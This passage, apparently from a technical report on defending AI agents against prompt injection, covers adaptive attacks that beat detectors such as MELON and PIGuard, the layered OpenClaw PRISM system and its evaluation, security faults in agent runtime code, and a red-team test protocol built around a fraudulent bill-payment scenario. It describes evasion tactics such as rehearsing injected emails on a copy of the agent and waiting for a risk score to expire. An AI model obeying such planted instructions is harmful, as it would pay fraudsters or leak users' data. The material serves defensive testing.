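| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
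| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

MELON runs the agent a second time on a harmless summarising task and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. It appeared to protect Gemini completely, but the search beat it in 89% of cases. In a separate comparison on Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

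On GPT-5 Mini, delimiters, PIGuard and Model Armor each reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks by 19 to 28 percentage points. If the cases are independent, chance would not easily explain reductions this large. The researchers expect attackers with a larger budget to overcome much of this resistance. PIGuard also reduced Gemini's utility from 74% to 39%.

The other defences against prompt injection did no better. For example, MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist planted instructions, had an ASR of 2% against fixed attacks and 96% against the search.

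More than 500 people also attacked some of these systems in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The gap is partly due to the number of people trying, since the best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs because the fixed plans these designs use would have defeated the attack in most of the scenarios. They recommend testing such designs on tasks where the right actions depend on what the agent reads. They also left out AgentDojo's banking tasks, so the study did not test a fixed rule about payments.

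The models date from 2025, so the exact rates would probably differ today. Attack methods have also developed since. *IterInject* (2026) describes a program that diagnoses why an attack failed and uses the diagnosis to improve the next attempt.

### A 1% chance, repeated

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that all 100 attempts fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

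1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.366 = 63.4%

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With 299 attempts, the chance is 95%. To keep the risk over 100 attempts below 5%, the defence would have to hold the success rate to about 1 in 2,000 per attempt.

In the competition, 1.1% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, protected by MELON. At that rate, 100 independent submissions would have a 67% chance of at least one success.

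Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker learns from each failure, so later attempts may be more likely to work. But a fixed rule that blocks every payment to a new account will block the hundredth attempt just like the first, unless the attacker finds a gap in it. In the automated search, success usually levelled off after 100 to 200 attempts. This suggests that some cases were easy to break and others were very difficult, which a single average rate would not show.

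A fraudster could test versions of an email on his own phone with the same agent and send the user only the one that worked, so limiting how many emails a stranger can send would not limit the number of attempts.

### When a second layer helps

Suppose two layers each stop 60% of attacks, so each lets 40% through. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past both is:

0.4 × 0.4 = 16%

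If both layers miss exactly the same attacks, 40% still get through and the second layer adds nothing. The general formula is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two defence layers each miss 40% of attacks, but the second misses 80% of those that get past the first, the combined failure rate is 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%, twice the 16% expected if the layers failed independently.

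In practice, layers often miss the same attacks. In MobileWorldSafety, adding a scanner and an action check to the warning reduced the attack success rate by only 1.3 percentage points. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined. An adaptive attacker makes the overlap worse by choosing text that passes every layer.

Layers are more likely to complement each other when they rely on different information. For example, the fraudulent email may fool two models that both read it, but the fixed payment rule does not use the email as input.

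False alarms accumulate as well. If two layers each wrongly block 5% of legitimate actions, independently of each other, together they block 9.75%.

### OpenClaw PRISM: ten checks and a running score

Li (2026), in *OpenClaw PRISM*, describes a system that combines many layers. It attaches to OpenClaw, one of the computer-based agents discussed earlier, without changing OpenClaw's own code. PRISM can step in at ten points:

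| Stage | Number of points | What PRISM can do |
|---|---|---|
| A message arrives and the software builds the prompt | 2 | Scan the text and add a warning for the model |
| Before a tool runs | 1 | Block the tool, command, file or network address |
| After a tool returns | 2 | Scan the result and remove suspicious text before storing it |
| Before a message leaves | 2 | Search for secrets and stop the message |
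| Managing sessions | 3 | Block new sub-agents, clear old records and restore them after a restart |

PRISM keeps a risk score that rises with each suspicious event. At a low threshold, it warns the model not to follow instructions in outside content. At a higher one it blocks high-risk tools, and at a still higher one it stops the agent from creating sub-agents. The score can catch an attack that spreads weak signals over several steps. It expires after a set time so that a false alarm does not restrict the agent forever, but an attacker can wait for it to expire between steps.

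In the electricity bill example, an email asking for the user's bank balance might raise the score. If the operator had classed payments as high-risk, a high enough score would stop the agent from paying even a genuine bill. A stranger could send crude instructions just to block the payment. The final search for secrets looks for set patterns, such as those of passwords and access keys, so it would miss a bank balance unless the operator had added a pattern for it.

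#### How the layers interfere

PRISM scans tool results in two stages. Simple rules score the text first, and a language model may then examine anything suspicious. If the score is very high, PRISM labels the text malicious without using the model. In one test with prepared model answers, the scanner classified 26 of 30 texts correctly. The other four were harmless, but their scores were so high that PRISM labelled them malicious without using the model.

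A failed layer can also affect the others. If the scanner does not respond, PRISM raises the risk score. This is safer than treating the text as harmless, but it caused PRISM to block harmless training material that quoted an attack.

#### What the evaluation measured

Li compared five configurations on 80 handwritten cases, 44 of them attacks and 36 harmless. The scanner used a small model running on the same computer. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

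| Configuration | Attacks blocked, of 44 | Harmless cases blocked, of 36 | Time that 95% of cases stayed within |
|---|---|---|---|
| No PRISM | 0 | 0 | Under 0.01 ms |
| Text rules only | 18 | 8 | 0.05 ms |
| PRISM's ten checks, without the scanner model | 20 | 7 | 0.6 ms |
| Ten checks and scanner model | 24 | 5 | 12.5 s |
| Full PRISM, with a separate policy check on tools | 42 | 5 | 15.8 s |

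The scanner model improved both results, blocking four more attacks and two fewer harmless cases. The much larger gain in the last row, from 24 to 42 attacks blocked, came from the 18 attacks that tested who may call a tool and with which commands. Only the separate policy check covered those. On the other 26 attacks, full PRISM did no better than the configuration above it. The improvement from 54.5% to 95.5% therefore depends on how many cases of each kind Li wrote.

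This is still a reason to combine a scanner with a policy check, since they cover different attacks, but it is not evidence that several layers protect against the same attack. With 42 of 44 attacks blocked, the exact 95% confidence interval for the block rate is about 84% to 99%, and it applies only to attacks like those tested.

Li describes the results as preliminary. The cases ran PRISM's components in a test program rather than in a complete agent, and no attacker adapted to the defences. The evaluation also did not include a run without the accumulated risk score to measure how much the score contributed.

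Most cases took only a few milliseconds, but a wait of more than 12 seconds before a tap would be too long on a phone, where the screen may change in the meantime.

### Faults in the code that enforces the rules

PRISM assumes that OpenClaw itself is basically sound. In June 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues examined that software in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, collecting 446 published security advisories for which they could recover the faulty code. Maintainers had rated 12 of the faults critical and 134 high in severity.

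Many of the faults were in the kind of code that earlier sections rely on to control the model:

- At least 105 involved missing or faulty checks on who a user was or what they were allowed to do.
- In 16, a list of forbidden items was incomplete.
- In 15, the software followed a link from a permitted file to a forbidden one.
- In 10, something could change between the check and the action, as with a screen that changes before a tap.

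An agent can therefore be unsafe even when its model refuses a malicious instruction. For example, the software might check for permission only after a tool has started to act. PRISM is also weak here because its check on protected files does not resolve such links.

The number of advisories depends on how closely people have examined OpenClaw as well as on the quality of its code, and the study does not cover phone agents. But a phone's permission code could contain the same types of error. Even a protected component such as Aura's kernel could contain them, because hardware protection can show that nobody has altered the code but not that the code is correct.

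Automated tools can find some of these faults. Zhang and colleagues wrote rules for two existing code scanners using 229 of the advisories, then tested them on the 217 published later. One scanner's detection rate rose from 21.7% to 66.8%, and the other's from 13.8% to 75.1%. The study counted any warning in a file that the fix changed as a detection, which is a generous measure.

The two scanners produced more than 7,000 warnings on OpenClaw's current code. The researchers checked 50, and only 6 (12%) matched the fault that the scanner's rule described. The scanners were also poor at detecting incomplete lists, because nothing in the code shows what is missing. For example, a scanner might not flag a payment rule that covers immediate payments but omits scheduled ones. To find that gap, a tester would have to try to schedule a payment to the fraudster's account.

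### A test protocol for several apps

The following protocol combines ideas from the work cited in this and earlier sections. None of the studies described here used all of it.

1. **State the attacker.** Say what the attacker controls, knows and can observe. Test a stranger, a hostile app and a malicious tool separately.
2. **Run clean and attacked versions of each task.** Include harmless cases that resemble the attack, such as an electricity company that really has changed its account.
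3. **Use workflows of one, two and more apps.** Report them separately, because an average could hide failures on long tasks.
4. **Keep some apps unseen.** Choose apps that the developers did not use when writing rules, training detectors or setting thresholds.
5. **Remove each layer in turn.** Also test each layer alone. If two layers stop the same attacks, removing either one may change nothing, which would make both look useless.
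6. **Give an adaptive attacker a stated budget.** Let the attacker study the complete defence, and report success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Include skilled people as well as automated searches.
7. **Use several models.** Keep the defence the same so that a resistant model does not get credit for a weak defence, or the reverse. Aura's test changed the model, the interface and the checks together.
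8. **Repeat the runs and give intervals.** Ten runs of one task are not ten independent tasks, so calculate the intervals from differences between tasks.
9. **Measure the cost.** Report utility, stalled runs, wrongly blocked actions, delay and the number of requests to the user.
10. **Make parts of the defence fail.** Switch off the scanner, delay its answer and restart the agent in the middle of a task. Check that no action runs before its approval.

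If none of 299 independent runs ends in a successful attack, a tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1% for attacks of the kind tested.

With five layers, the full protocol compares 12 configurations: no defence, the full set, each layer alone, and the full set with each layer removed in turn. Testing each configuration on 30 tasks and three models, with 100 adaptive attempts per task, would take 108,000 runs. A smaller plan would use fixed attacks for all 12 configurations and adaptive attacks only for the undefended agent and the full set. The adaptive part would need 18,000 runs, or about 300 hours of emulator time at one minute per run, which testers could spread across many machines.

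Under this plan, fixed attacks may make a useful layer look unnecessary. Before deciding to drop a layer, testers should repeat the adaptive attack with that layer removed.

### The electricity bill under this protocol

The test would divide the user's request into three workflows, each with its own clean and attacked versions.

| Workflow | Clean versions | Attacked versions |
|---|---|---|
| Mail only: find the bill and report the amount | An ordinary bill; a bill that asks for a reference number | Planted text asks the agent to forward another email |
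| Mail and bank: pay the bill | The usual account; an unusually high bill; a genuine change of account | A fraudster changes the account; a hostile app covers the payment page |
| Mail, bank and chat: pay and message the flatmate | The same three bills, followed by a message with half the amount | The same two attacks; planted text asks for the bank balance in the message |

Testers would set up the rules and thresholds with one bank app and one mail app, then repeat the tests with different bank and mail apps. The stranger could rehearse each email 100 times on a copy of the agent before sending it. The hostile app could draw over other apps but not access the bank's data, and it would get 100 attempts to place and time its overlay.

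Before running the test, the developers should say what each defence is meant to prevent. Isolation, for example, is not meant to detect a false account number, so a payment to the fraudster would count against the complete system but not against isolation. The table lists results that would count against each defence.

| Defence | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Isolation between apps | Planted text in the email leads to a request for the bank balance, and the balance reaches the chat app |
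| Declared app functions | The agent calls a fake bank app or uses a function that it has no permission to call |
| Screen checks | The agent accepts a payee from the overlay or taps while another app covers the bank, or ordinary notifications often stop the payment |
| Scanning for instructions | The adaptive attacker succeeds as often with the scanner as without it, or the scanner removes genuine bills |
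| Fixed plan and data labels | Planted text adds a step, the account number loses its "from an email" label, or a reworded balance reaches the flatmate |
| Payment rule | The agent pays a new account without the required check, or pays the same bill twice |
| Confirmation | The screen shows a different account from the one in the pending payment, or many users approve the fraudulent change |
| All layers together | The full set stops no more attacks than its best layer alone, or it stops them mainly by leaving genuine bills unpaid |

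Testers should investigate any payment to the fraudster, even if the overall attack success rate (ASR) is low. They should trace which layers received the false account number and why each let it through. If the payment rule failed because the bank's app described the account differently, the developers could correct the rule and run the whole test again, letting the attacker adapt to the correction.

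Tests of the confirmation step need real participants, because a simulated user who always refuses would make every attack fail, and one who always approves would make the dialog useless. Participants should see many genuine bills and only an occasional fraudulent one, as they would in ordinary use.
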